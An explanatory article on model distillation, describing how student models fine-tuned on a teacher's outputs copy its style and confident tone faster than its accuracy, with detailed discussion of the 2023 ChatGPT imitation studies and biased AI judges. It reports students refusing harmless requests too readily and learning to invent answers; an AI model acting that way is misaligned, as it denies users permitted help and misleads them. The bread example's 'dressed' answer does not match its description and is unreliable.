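# Style inherited from teacher models through fine-tuning data

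## Training one language model on another's outputs

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. To turn a model into an assistant, developers train it on example answers. People once wrote most of these examples, but now another language model, usually a stronger one, tends to write them. This practice is called distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and the model trained on its output as the student. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train assistants, Lambert (2025) judges that machine-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones because most people cannot write better ones at scale. The hardest reasoning problems are a partial exception.

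Along with the teacher's answers, a student model learns its phrasing, layout and confident tone, and it learns these more readily than the teacher's accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied its style far better than its factual accuracy.

### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens, much of it web text. The resulting base model continues text but has no settled habit of answering questions. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if filling out a quiz. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, received an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied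 George W. Bush, then continued with text about an executive order, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects most of this. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with an example response, and trains the model to reproduce that response by making its exact tokens more probable.

Preference optimisation works on whole responses. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a person or a judge model has marked one of each pair as better. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model that gives each response a score r, such that

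P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Either way the reward goes to whatever the judge tends to like, and the model also learns what to avoid, which SFT never shows it.

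Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts a model trained on, describes this program as a fixed set of rules that returns yes or no. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public example. It describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data and the recipe at every stage. The mathematics checker compares the model's result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. The code checker runs tests. A third program, the only one that bears directly on form, checks whether a response obeys every constraint in the prompt.

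Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, summarizes this by saying that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgment. The summary is good but a little too simple, because a judge's taste can also enter during reinforcement learning, and assistant-style text can enter before any fine-tuning, as the Olmo 3 recipe shows below.

### The fine-tuning loss

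Call the prompt x and the teacher's response y, made up of tokens y_1 to y_T. Let p be the probability that the student assigns. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

L = − Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)), summed over t = 1 to T.

For each token in the teacher's response, the student assigns a probability based on the prompt and the teacher's preceding tokens. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, one given 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, and the adjustment is largest for the tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability.

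This is the same loss as in pretraining. Apart from the data, the main difference is that developers usually leave the prompt out of the sum, so the student learns to write answers but not questions. Gudibande and colleagues did this when they trained models to imitate ChatGPT.

Two features of the formula matter for style. First, it has no term for truth. If the teacher opens with "Certainly" and then gets a date wrong, the student lowers its loss by copying both, and the formula gives the opening word the same weight as the date. Second, during training the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. After training, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes.

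### Three kinds of distillation

The loss above describes distillation on the teacher's text. Kim and Rush (2016) introduced this procedure in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, before chat assistants existed. They train a teacher, have it write an output for each input in the training set, and train the student on those outputs as if they were ordinary data. Ideally the student would match the probability the teacher gives to every possible output, but there are far too many to sum over, so they use one highly probable output in place of all of them.

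Distillation on token probabilities uses more of what the teacher computes than training on its text does. Suppose that, at the start of an answer, the teacher gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.7, "Sure" 0.2 and "Yes" 0.1. A student trained on text sees only the word the teacher wrote, while one trained on the probabilities sees all three numbers. The loss at that position is then − Σ q(k) log p(k), where q is the teacher's probability for token k and p is the student's. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from an AI company that sells access to training tools, points out that training on sampled text leads to the same objective. Over a thousand answers, the student would see "Certainly" about 700 times, so text shows it the same habits with more noise.

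In on-policy distillation, the student, rather than the teacher, writes the response. The teacher scores each token as log q − log p, where q is the probability the teacher gave the token and p is the probability the student gave it. If the student opens with "Yes", which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave 0.1, the score is about −1.6 and training makes the student less likely to open that way. Thinking Machines compares ordinary distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games reach positions a novice will rarely see. On-policy distillation is closer to having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

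The grades measure what the teacher would probably have written, which may not be correct. In one of the company's examples, a small student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The larger teacher penalised the phrases that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the preceding text.

The method takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, at least for reasoning. Thinking Machines cites a result from Alibaba's Qwen3 team, whose student model scored 74.4% on a 2024 mathematics competition after 1,800 hours of processor time, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 hours of reinforcement learning.

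Outsiders can seldom use either of these richer methods on a commercial model. They reach it through an interface that accepts prompts and returns text, and Gudibande and colleagues noted in 2023 that such interfaces hid the next-token probabilities, the training data and the architecture. On-policy distillation also requires the teacher to score tokens that the student chose, and *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, adds that both models must divide text into tokens in the same way. Even the text may be incomplete, since Techzine, a trade news site, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer fully disclose their models' reasoning steps. Anyone with the hardware can run a model with downloadable weights, such as Qwen3, and read the probabilities directly. But an outsider training a student on ChatGPT or Claude in practice has only the teacher's text to work with. Jang,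 Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, define distillation as supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's responses.

### How a teacher's text or taste gets into a student

The direct way to get responses from a commercial model is to pay to send it prompts and save its replies. Jang and colleagues note that providers now forbid the use of their outputs to train competing models, and have reported attempts to collect them anyway. Anthropic alleges that such attempts involved millions of conversations with Claude. Responses can also be collected for free. Without querying ChatGPT, Gudibande and colleagues gathered about 50,000 usable ChatGPT dialogues from ShareGPT (a site where users posted their conversations), 27,000 responses from a research corpus, and 10,000 examples from public Discord channels.

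A developer can also download a synthetic dataset that someone else made. Stanford's Alpaca, from 2023, had 52,000 examples. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of worked reasoning, has roughly ten billion tokens. Olmo 3, from an American research institute, has at least three families of teacher models, two of them Chinese. About a third of the 2.27 million prompts in the fine-tuning data for its smaller reasoning model are mathematics problems from OpenThoughts 3, with answers by QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team. DeepSeek's R1 model wrote the answers for chat and safety prompts. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long reasoning trace, OpenAI's GPT models produced examples of tool use.

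Ettinger and colleagues removed from the data any responses that mentioned other developers, as well as reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or showed signs of Chinese political values. Filters like these remove the teacher's name and some of its opinions, but they don't target its sentence structure.

A model can be trained on another model's outputs during pretraining without its developers intending it. If ChatGPT's answers were already all over the web in 2023, as Gudibande and colleagues observed, a web crawler collecting pretraining data will pick some of them up. It is hard to establish how much of a given base model's training data they make up, since few people label the pages. Some developers also add assistant text on purpose. The Olmo 3 team included instructions and reasoning traces in a "midtraining" phase of 100 billion tokens, between pretraining and fine-tuning.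 The released base model has therefore been trained on a good deal of assistant-style writing before SFT begins, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a base model as a baseline without that style.

In preference data, the teacher writes the better response. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response in every pair and Qwen3 0.6B, about a fiftieth of the size, wrote the rejected one. Fine-tuning directly on the larger model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, but the same responses helped when paired with the worse ones. The training signal is the difference between the two responses. Presumably that holds for style as well, so training should reinforce a habit that only the larger Qwen model has and have little effect on one that both share.

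Finally, a teacher can act as a judge, in which case the student may never train on its writing. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, general chat made up about a fifth of the prompts. No program can check whether a chat reply is good, so Qwen3 32B scored each one from 0 to 1. The same model had written the preferred responses one stage earlier. Much of the appeal of AI judges is their low cost, which Lambert puts at under a cent per judgment, compared with a dollar or more for a human preference judgment. He also describes AI preferences as low in noise and high in bias, and cites work in which models favoured their own responses over those of others. A student trained against such a judge could drift towards the judge's style without copying its text.

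### What counts as style

Style means the features of form that can vary while the content stays the same: word choice, syntax, layout, length, tone and expressed certainty. Lambert treats layout separately as "format", but student models learn it from the same text as the other features, so it makes sense to count it as part of style.

Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. A plain answer:

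> Bread goes stale because its starch recrystallises and the crumb firms up. This happens faster in the fridge than on the counter. Freezing slows it right down.

And the same answer, dressed as many assistants would dress it:

Bread goes stale because its starch recrystallises, which makes the crumb firmer. This happens faster in the fridge than on the counter, and much more slowly in the freezer.

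The dressed version gives no more information about bread than the plain one, but its style differs at every level. It is 44 words long, compared with 27 for the plain version, and has a greeting, bullets and bold type. It also replaces verbs with nouns, so "recrystallises" becomes "recrystallisation". A subtler difference is that it twice uses the sequence determiner, adjective, noun ("a firmer crumb", "a dramatic slowdown"), which never appears in the plain version. Jang and colleagues count sequences of three to five grammatical categories, with the words themselves removed, to capture form without subject matter.

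Real comparisons rarely separate format from content. Lambert illustrates format with a short and a long answer on how to sleep better, but the long one adds advice about morning light. Longer answers often add content like this, so a reader who prefers the longer answer may be responding to its length or to what it says.

Of the layers of style, expressed certainty fits the definition worst. The word "definitely" adds no fact about the subject, but it signals how far the reader can rely on the sentence, so a model can use it wrongly. A model is well calibrated if the answers it presents as certain are nearly always right and those it hedges are wrong more often. A student model can learn to copy its teacher's "definitely" in an afternoon of fine-tuning, whether or not it has the teacher's knowledge.

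## The ChatGPT imitation experiments of 2023

In the spring of 2023, several university teams announced that they had come close to matching OpenAI's models for a few hundred dollars. They had all fine-tuned LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta released in February, on text written by OpenAI's models. Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested this approach and found that the fine-tuned models copied ChatGPT's style but gained almost no ability. The finding about style has held up well, but other teams' results showed within weeks that the one about ability was too sweeping.

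### The claims of near parity

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on a dataset whose responses came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT. The data and training together cost less than $600. The five students on the team then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred Alpaca's in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89. The team reported that Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than text-davinci-003, and that it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Its answers were also shorter than ChatGPT's, as were text-davinci-003's.

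Two weeks later, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) made a bolder claim. It introduced a 13B model trained on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations for around $300, and claimed in its title that the model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. A note to the title called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 had scored answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale, and Vicuna's total of 638 points was 92% of ChatGPT's 693. But a ratio of total scores makes the weaker model look better than it is. Even LLaMA-13B without fine-tuning, which often failed to follow instructions at all, scored 513 out of 800 when it was compared with Vicuna. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

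The Berkeley group had made a similar claim in April. *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande et al., 2023) reported that crowd workers rated its 13B model at least equal to ChatGPT in over half of cases, and suggested that careful data collection might help small models more than sheer size would. It also mentioned, almost in passing, that small models might inherit a confident style before they inherit the facts to go with it, and recommended studying this further. All seven researchers then worked on the May paper that investigated the question.

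### How the test worked

Gudibande and colleagues distinguished broad imitation, which aims to copy everything the teacher does, from task-specific imitation, which aims to copy how it does one task. For broad imitation, they used ShareGPT-Mix, the collection of freely available ChatGPT text described in the previous section. Its prompts were varied, with an average BLEU similarity (a measure of overlapping word sequences) of 8% between each query and its nearest neighbour, compared with 61% for an established instruction dataset of similar size.

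For task-specific imitation, the researchers built NQ-Synthetic, a dataset named after Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions such as who voiced a film character or when a team last won a title. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from the benchmark's validation set, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000. Each answer was a few words long.

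The students were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B. The imitation data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. According to Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023), both LLaMA models had been pretrained on a trillion tokens, over 6,000 times the largest amount of imitation data.

About 70 crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then compared the students with ChatGPT on 255 prompts that were not in the training data. Each worker saw an instruction and two unlabelled answers in random order, and chose the better one or called them equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority choice counted. GPT-4 separately judged answers to the same prompts.

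Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This figure counts ties in the student's favour. A perfect copy of ChatGPT would also score 70% if the workers called 40% of pairs equal and split the rest evenly. So the result looks a lot like parity, but it doesn't mean that the student beat its teacher.

### How closely the students matched ChatGPT's style

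To measure style, the team gave the same prompts to ChatGPT and to student models trained on increasing amounts of its text, then compared the answers.

| Measure | LLaMA, no imitation data | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
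| Single-word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The last column shows how often ChatGPT matches itself, which is the benchmark for the other columns. ChatGPT picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question with a list on one occasion and with paragraphs on the next. When it wrote a list the first time, it wrote one again 83% of the time. A perfect copy of ChatGPT would therefore score 83% on lists, rather than 100%. The best student scored 81%.

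The same reasoning gives a common scale for the whole table. If b is the base model's score, s the student's and c the second ChatGPT answer's, the share of the gap that imitation closed is

(s − b) / (c − b).

For lists, that is (81 − 13) / (83 − 13), or 97%. At 150 million tokens, it is 100% for tone, 94% for length, 87% for summary paragraphs and 77% for word overlap. Word overlap probably lags because it depends partly on content, and a student model that can't produce the right answer will miss some of the words in it.

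Tone moved fastest. It had already reached ChatGPT's level at 20 million tokens, when the students matched only half of ChatGPT's lists. (The next section takes up why confidence travels so much faster than knowledge.)

The measures for lists and summary paragraphs count only the cases where ChatGPT used the feature. A student that answered everything with a list would score 100%, so the second ChatGPT answer's score is more a target than an upper limit. The table does not show how often the students wrote lists where ChatGPT did not. The tone scores also come from a single judge, GPT-4, which called even the base model authoritative 57% of the time.

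### Accuracy after broad and task-specific training

The broad imitation models were, however, no more accurate than their base models on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and Natural Questions, and more imitation data did not help. The Natural Questions scores are the clearest evidence, because the team also trained models specifically for that test.

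In a second version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) added a summarisation test. They had ChatGPT summarise online posts, trained students on those summaries, and scored the students' summaries of news articles by word overlap with reference summaries.

| Model | Training data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
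| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad (ShareGPT-Mix) | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | task-specific | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad (ShareGPT-Mix) | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | task-specific | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

Broad imitation lowered the score on factual questions by seven points for the smaller model and five for the larger. Training on six thousand short examples aimed at such questions instead raised the score by five points for the smaller model and seven for the larger, 13B model, closing nearly two thirds of the larger model's gap with ChatGPT. The team concluded that copying one behaviour is far more feasible than copying a whole model.

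That seems right but incomplete. The task-specific models probably did not learn many facts, since the test covers thousands of people, songs and dates, and few of them can have come up in 6,000 synthetic questions. Meta's own figures suggest that the models learned the expected answer format instead. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer. In *LLaMA*, the base models scored 16.8 and 20.1 when given only the question, almost exactly the starting scores in the table. With five worked examples in the prompt, and without any fine-tuning, they scored 22.0 and 28.1. Task-specific imitation reached 22 and 27. With 64 examples, the 13B base model scored 31.9, slightly above the score that Gudibande and colleagues reported for ChatGPT, though the prompts were different.

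So most of the gain could have come from learning to answer in two words. Answer length could also explain some of the loss after broad imitation, since a student model that has learned to reply in paragraphs will fail an exact-match test even when its reply contains the right name. But it can't easily explain all of the loss. When the team used a prompt that gave three worked examples and demanded one or two words at most, accuracy still slipped as imitation data increased. On MMLU, the evaluators took the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability, so long replies couldn't lower the score, and broad imitation still brought no gain.

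Consistent with this, broad imitation helped with summarisation. At 7B parameters, it helped almost as much as training on summaries did, because the facts are already in the article and the student model mostly has to present them in the expected way.

### A well-formed answer with the wrong content

The paper's main illustration is a question about how actor-critic methods improve over REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. In REINFORCE, a program called the policy chooses actions, and the algorithm makes the actions that preceded a high total reward more likely. The total varies a lot from one attempt to the next, so learning is noisy. Actor-critic methods keep the policy, now called the actor, and add a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation. The actor then learns from the difference between the reward it received and the critic's estimate,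 which is a much steadier signal.

ChatGPT opened with an overview, gave three numbered points and finished with a paragraph beginning "Overall". The first point was weak because ChatGPT presented function approximation as an advance, although REINFORCE can use it too. The other two points correctly described the critic and the steadier signal.

The imitation model also opened with an overview, went on to a list and closed with "Overall". Each of its four points has the shape of a textbook contrast, with actor-critic methods doing one thing "whereas" REINFORCE does another. The contrasts are wrong:

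- It claimed that actor-critic methods use one critic while REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. REINFORCE has no critic, and that is the whole difference.
- It gave REINFORCE a separate actor for each action as well. There is only one policy.
- It praised actor-critic methods for learning the policy and the actor at the same time. The actor is the policy.
- It contrasted an "optimistic" estimate in actor-critic methods with the estimate of REINFORCE's critic, which again does not exist.

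Gudibande and colleagues call the answer completely inaccurate. That is a little harsh on the opening sentence, which correctly mentions a policy component and a value component, but fair to the rest. The student had learned to answer questions about improvement with a list of contrasts, and it filled the list with terms from the right field. Someone who knows the subject can see the problem in seconds, but to anyone else the wrong answer, which has one more point, looks as good as the correct one.

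### How style misled the judges

Most crowd workers lack the expertise or the time to check answers. Gudibande and colleagues argue that such people tend to pick the answer that sounds confident and correct. They inferred this from the gap between crowd workers' ratings and benchmark scores. The inference is natural, but other researchers tested it more directly.

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers judged the accuracy of answers that included short ones with several major factual errors and short ones with none. Their choices gave the correct answers a rating of 963 and the faulty ones 955 on Elo, the system used to rank chess players. On the usual scale, that gap means the better side wins about 51% of the time. Experts caught far more of the errors, though not all. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers varied how assertive the answers were. People preferred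 the more assertive ones, and assertiveness also distorted how they marked errors. The Berkeley explanation requires something very close to this.

GPT-4 did no better as a judge. Its ratings of the imitation models followed the same trends as the crowd's, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found part of the reason in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, one from plain LLaMA-13B and one from Vicuna, in both orders. In 14 of 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. It had followed the reasoning in the answers, in at least one case on a problem that it solved when asked separately. When GPT-4 first solved each problem on its own and then used its solution as a reference while judging, the failures fell to three.

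Length had a subtler effect. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers that contained lists by adding a reworded copy of each list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time, so it could detect plain repetition. But Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on a dozen datasets and found that GPT-4's preferences among the resulting models correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in their answers. Longer and more varied answers may be better, and Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 was merely counting distinct tokens.

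In one comparison, GPT-4 gave a higher win rate to a 7B model whose training data included GPT-written text than to a 65B model trained only on human-written data. But expert human raters, asked whether each answer was acceptable on its own, favoured the 65B model.

In 2023 developers often defended using GPT-4 as a judge because it agreed with people. Zheng and colleagues measured 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts when ties were left out, compared with 81% between experts. But two judges swayed by the same tone will agree with each other whether or not the answer is true.

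### What a better base model changed

Extra imitation data did almost nothing for ratings or accuracy, but a larger student improved both. The crowd's ratings, GPT-4's ratings and the benchmark scores all rose from GPT-2 to LLaMA 7B to LLaMA 13B. "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" interpreted this to mean that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to bring out what it already has. This nearly reversed what the Koala team had suggested in April. The paper advised open-source developers to build better base models rather than keep collecting ChatGPT transcripts.

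Three models are weak evidence for that, especially as GPT-2 dates from 2019 and differs from LLaMA in much more than size. Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning four base models, each with about seven billion parameters, on the same data mixture. Average scores across six tests rose with the amount of pretraining data, from 22.2 for OPT (180 billion tokens) to 26.2 for Pythia (300 billion), 38.3 for LLaMA (one trillion) and 45.7 for LLaMA-2 (two trillion). The differences must therefore come almost entirely from pretraining, so the Berkeley paper looks right on this point.

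It also concluded that a company whose advantage lies in its base model has little to fear from imitators, while one that fine-tunes a freely available base model on its own data is easier to copy, because the fine-tuning is the part that imitation captures.

### Inherited refusals

The imitation models learned some useful behavior from ChatGPT's transcripts, including avoiding toxic language and refusing certain requests, which OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to do. On RealToxicityPrompts, a test in which a model continues a piece of text and an automatic scorer rates the result for toxicity, they were clearly less toxic than plain LLaMA, and their toxicity fell further with more imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues considered this a good use of imitation, since a developer with a strong base model can get a teacher's safety behavior without paying people to write examples of it.

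The students could overdo it, though. Wang and colleagues prompted models to produce hateful text about different groups. Plain LLaMA 13B did so 83% of the time and ChatGPT 28%, but LLaMA trained on ShareGPT conversations did so only 2.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the student had learned to refuse too readily and declined anything even moderately risky, while ChatGPT balanced the risk against being helpful. If so, this is a more benign version of the actor-critic answer, because the student had learned the wording of a refusal without learning much about when to use it.

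### How far the negative result holds

Gudibande and colleagues list three things that could change their conclusions. One is that ChatGPT may have trained on some of the benchmark questions, which would inflate its scores and make its lead over the student models look larger than it was. Inflated scores for ChatGPT could not explain why the student models failed to improve on their own base models.

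The students were also trained only with supervised fine-tuning, with no preference training in which the teacher acted as judge. It is hard to guess how such training would have changed the results. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* offers preliminary evidence that training on human preferences raises a model's assertiveness disproportionately. If a model judge has the same bias, preference training could have widened the gap between how confident the students sounded and how accurate they were.

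Their third point is that they collected data simply, mostly by gathering what people had already posted. This point matters more, because their own task-specific results show how much the choice of data can affect the results of imitation.

The list omits two limits. First, the paper elsewhere attributes the falling scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and terse benchmarks, and leaves open whether mixing in pretraining data would fix it. Second, the largest student had 13 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues later trained LLaMA 65B on ShareGPT conversations. Its scores rose from 50 to 59 in school mathematics and from 46.9 to 56.2 in programming, but fell from 56.8 to 31.6 on a multilingual reading test, probably because the conversations contained so little text in languages other than English.

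Fine-tuning on ShareGPT data also raised benchmark scores when model size was held fixed. At 13B, one of the sizes Gudibande and colleagues had used, Wang and colleagues found that it raised MMLU from 42.3 to 49.3 and school mathematics from 14.5 to 27.0. Zheng and colleagues, training Vicuna on their own set of ShareGPT conversations, saw MMLU rise from 35.2 to 47.1 at 7B and from 47.0 to 52.1 at 13B. Their prompts included five worked examples, which had already shown the base models the format, so learning the format is unlikely to explain the gain. The amount of data doesn't explain the disagreement with Gudibande and colleagues either, since a 7B version trained on 184 million tokens, not far above their maximum, reached 44.1. Something in the data or the training recipe must have differed, but neither team isolated it. Even so, these results contradict the claim that broad imitation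 leaves ability unchanged.

The Vicuna figures support the other half of the Berkeley finding. Zheng and colleagues also trained a 7B model on just 3,000 selected conversations. GPT-4's average mark for its answers rose from 2.74 out of ten to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on the full set, which had about 77 times as many tokens, added almost ten more points on MMLU but raised GPT-4's average mark only to 6.00. So 3,000 conversations were enough to teach the style GPT-4 liked, but improving the model's knowledge took much more data.

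Responding directly to the Berkeley paper, Wang and colleagues agreed that no open dataset had made a student model as good as the best proprietary models, but argued that imitation could still bring large improvements if the data covered a wide enough range of skills. Gudibande and colleagues softened their summary in the 2024 version. They had called imitation a false promise in the first abstract. In the new one, they grant that it is useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but say it falls short of its full promise. They did not test students trained on long worked solutions in either version, though this kind of teacher text later did transfer ability.

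## Why students copy confidence without the knowledge behind it

In the Berkeley experiments, the share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative rose from 57% to 98%, while accuracy on factual questions fell. One reason is that a student can reduce the fine-tuning loss far more easily on tokens that carry form than on tokens that carry facts. The other is that the teacher's text contains its confident wording but not the knowledge behind it, so a student with less knowledge can't learn from the text where to hedge.

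### Repeated form and one-off facts

Suppose a student trains on 50,000 of ChatGPT's answers, and 20,000 of them close with a paragraph starting with "Overall". (These numbers are invented.) At first the student gives "Overall" a probability of 0.05 at that point, so the loss on that word is 3.0, and training adjusts the weights to make the word likelier. The next answer with this ending pushes the weights the same way, because the end of a list looks similar whether the list is about bread or reinforcement learning. After a few hundred such answers, the probability might be 0.6 and the loss on the word 0.5.

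Suppose only one of the 50,000 answers gives 1937 as the year a certain bridge opened. Gudibande and colleagues made a single pass through their data, so the student would get one update towards that date, followed by thousands about other things. The student can predict a closing paragraph from the end of a list, but it can't predict 1937 from a sentence about the bridge unless it has already learned the date.

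The student can, however, learn what kind of word belongs there. If the year is a single token, its loss splits into two parts:

−log p(1937) = −log p(a year) − log p(1937 | a year).

Suppose the student first gives a probability of 0.2 to writing an exact year, rather than something like "the late 1930s" or "about 1940", and a probability of 0.05 to 1937 among the possible years. The loss is 1.6 + 3.0 = 4.6. Training on many answers that give exact years with no qualifier raises the probability of an exact year to 0.98, which cuts the loss by about a third, to 3.0. The student now gives an exact year where it used to write something vaguer, but it has learned nothing new about the bridge, and the probability of 1937 among the possible years is still 0.05. The actor-critic answer in the previous section, which has a term of the right type in every slot, looks like the result of this kind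 of learning.

Students learn how much to hedge as they learn other features of style, through repetition. If nearly all of the teacher's sentences lack phrases like "probably" or "I'm not sure", the student sees thousands of unhedged examples, on every subject. Some facts also recur, but those that recur often in chat transcripts are mostly ones that a base model has already learned from the web.

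This account is an inference from the formula, because Gudibande and colleagues scored finished answers and did not measure the loss on individual tokens. It fits their finding that a little imitation data was enough for the students to match ChatGPT's tone, while even the largest amount left them well short of its accuracy.

### What fine-tuning draws out of a base model

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered a more general explanation in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If that fact is already in the graph, the model learns to give answers that are stored there. But if another question is about the name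 of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the film never appeared in pretraining, the correct answer, "Solo", trains the model to guess when the fact is missing from its graph.

Gudibande and colleagues agreed, and concluded that it may be best not to imitate better models at all during fine-tuning. This goes further than their advice to build better base models. If Schulman is right, the teacher's extra knowledge can harm the student.

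Zhou, Liu and colleagues reached a similar view of fine-tuning in the 2023 LIMA paper. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and in 43% of comparisons people rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better. They inferred that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format to answer in. The inference may well be right, but it rests largely on human preferences. Style easily sways those preferences, so a thousand examples could be enough to get good ratings without being enough for everything else.

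Goldberg (2023) gives the fullest written version of Schulman's argument in the essay *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, and limits it to questions a model must answer from memory. The problem doesn't arise when a model summarises a supplied text or writes a story. When a training question asks for something the model doesn't know, the model may memorise that single answer, which is harmless but of little use for other questions. Or it may generalise and learn to make something up. Goldberg applied this to models trained on GPT outputs. Since the student and the GPT model know different facts, the student will learn to invent answers, and may also learn to decline questions it could have answered.

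Readers raised good objections in the comments. One argued that developers usually update all of a model's weights, so training on "Solo" also stores the fact, just as pretraining would, and that pretraining doesn't teach models to lie. The point about storage is fair, but the claim about pretraining is doubtful, because *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) had already blamed this kind of imitation for the facts GPT-2 and GPT-3 invented.

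Another reader cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, where models made things up less often after SFT than before it, but the rate rose again after reinforcement learning. A third replied that the chart pooled models of different sizes, and that only the largest made things up less after SFT than after reinforcement learning. A simpler problem is that Goldberg's argument doesn't cover the tasks these figures come from, such as summarisation, where the model has to stick to a given text.

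In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions from memory, and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned new facts much more slowly than facts that agreed with its existing knowledge. As it learned the new facts, it hallucinated more, roughly in proportion to the number it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of this increase.

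This supports Schulman's claim about the harm, but not the idea that fine-tuning can only draw out what a model already knows, since the model did eventually learn new facts. It also suggests that Schulman's mechanism had a limited role in the Berkeley results. After a single pass over the data, the students had probably learned few of the unfamiliar facts in ChatGPT's answers, and so suffered little of the resulting harm. Their Natural Questions scores can't settle this, because an exact-match test gives zero to both an invented answer and "I don't know".

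### How imitation miscalibrates

Gao's argument is about behaviour cloning, which trains a model to make an expert's demonstrations as probable as possible. It doesn't depend on how the model stores facts. Gao was writing about human experts, but SFT on a teacher's text is also behaviour cloning. An expert who knows more than the model rarely needs to stop and ask for information. The model learns to ask just as rarely, so it has to fill the gaps in its knowledge some other way.

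Let h be a fact that the expert had and the model lacks, and x what the expert wrote. The best the model can do is to match the overall probability

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), summed over the possible values of h.

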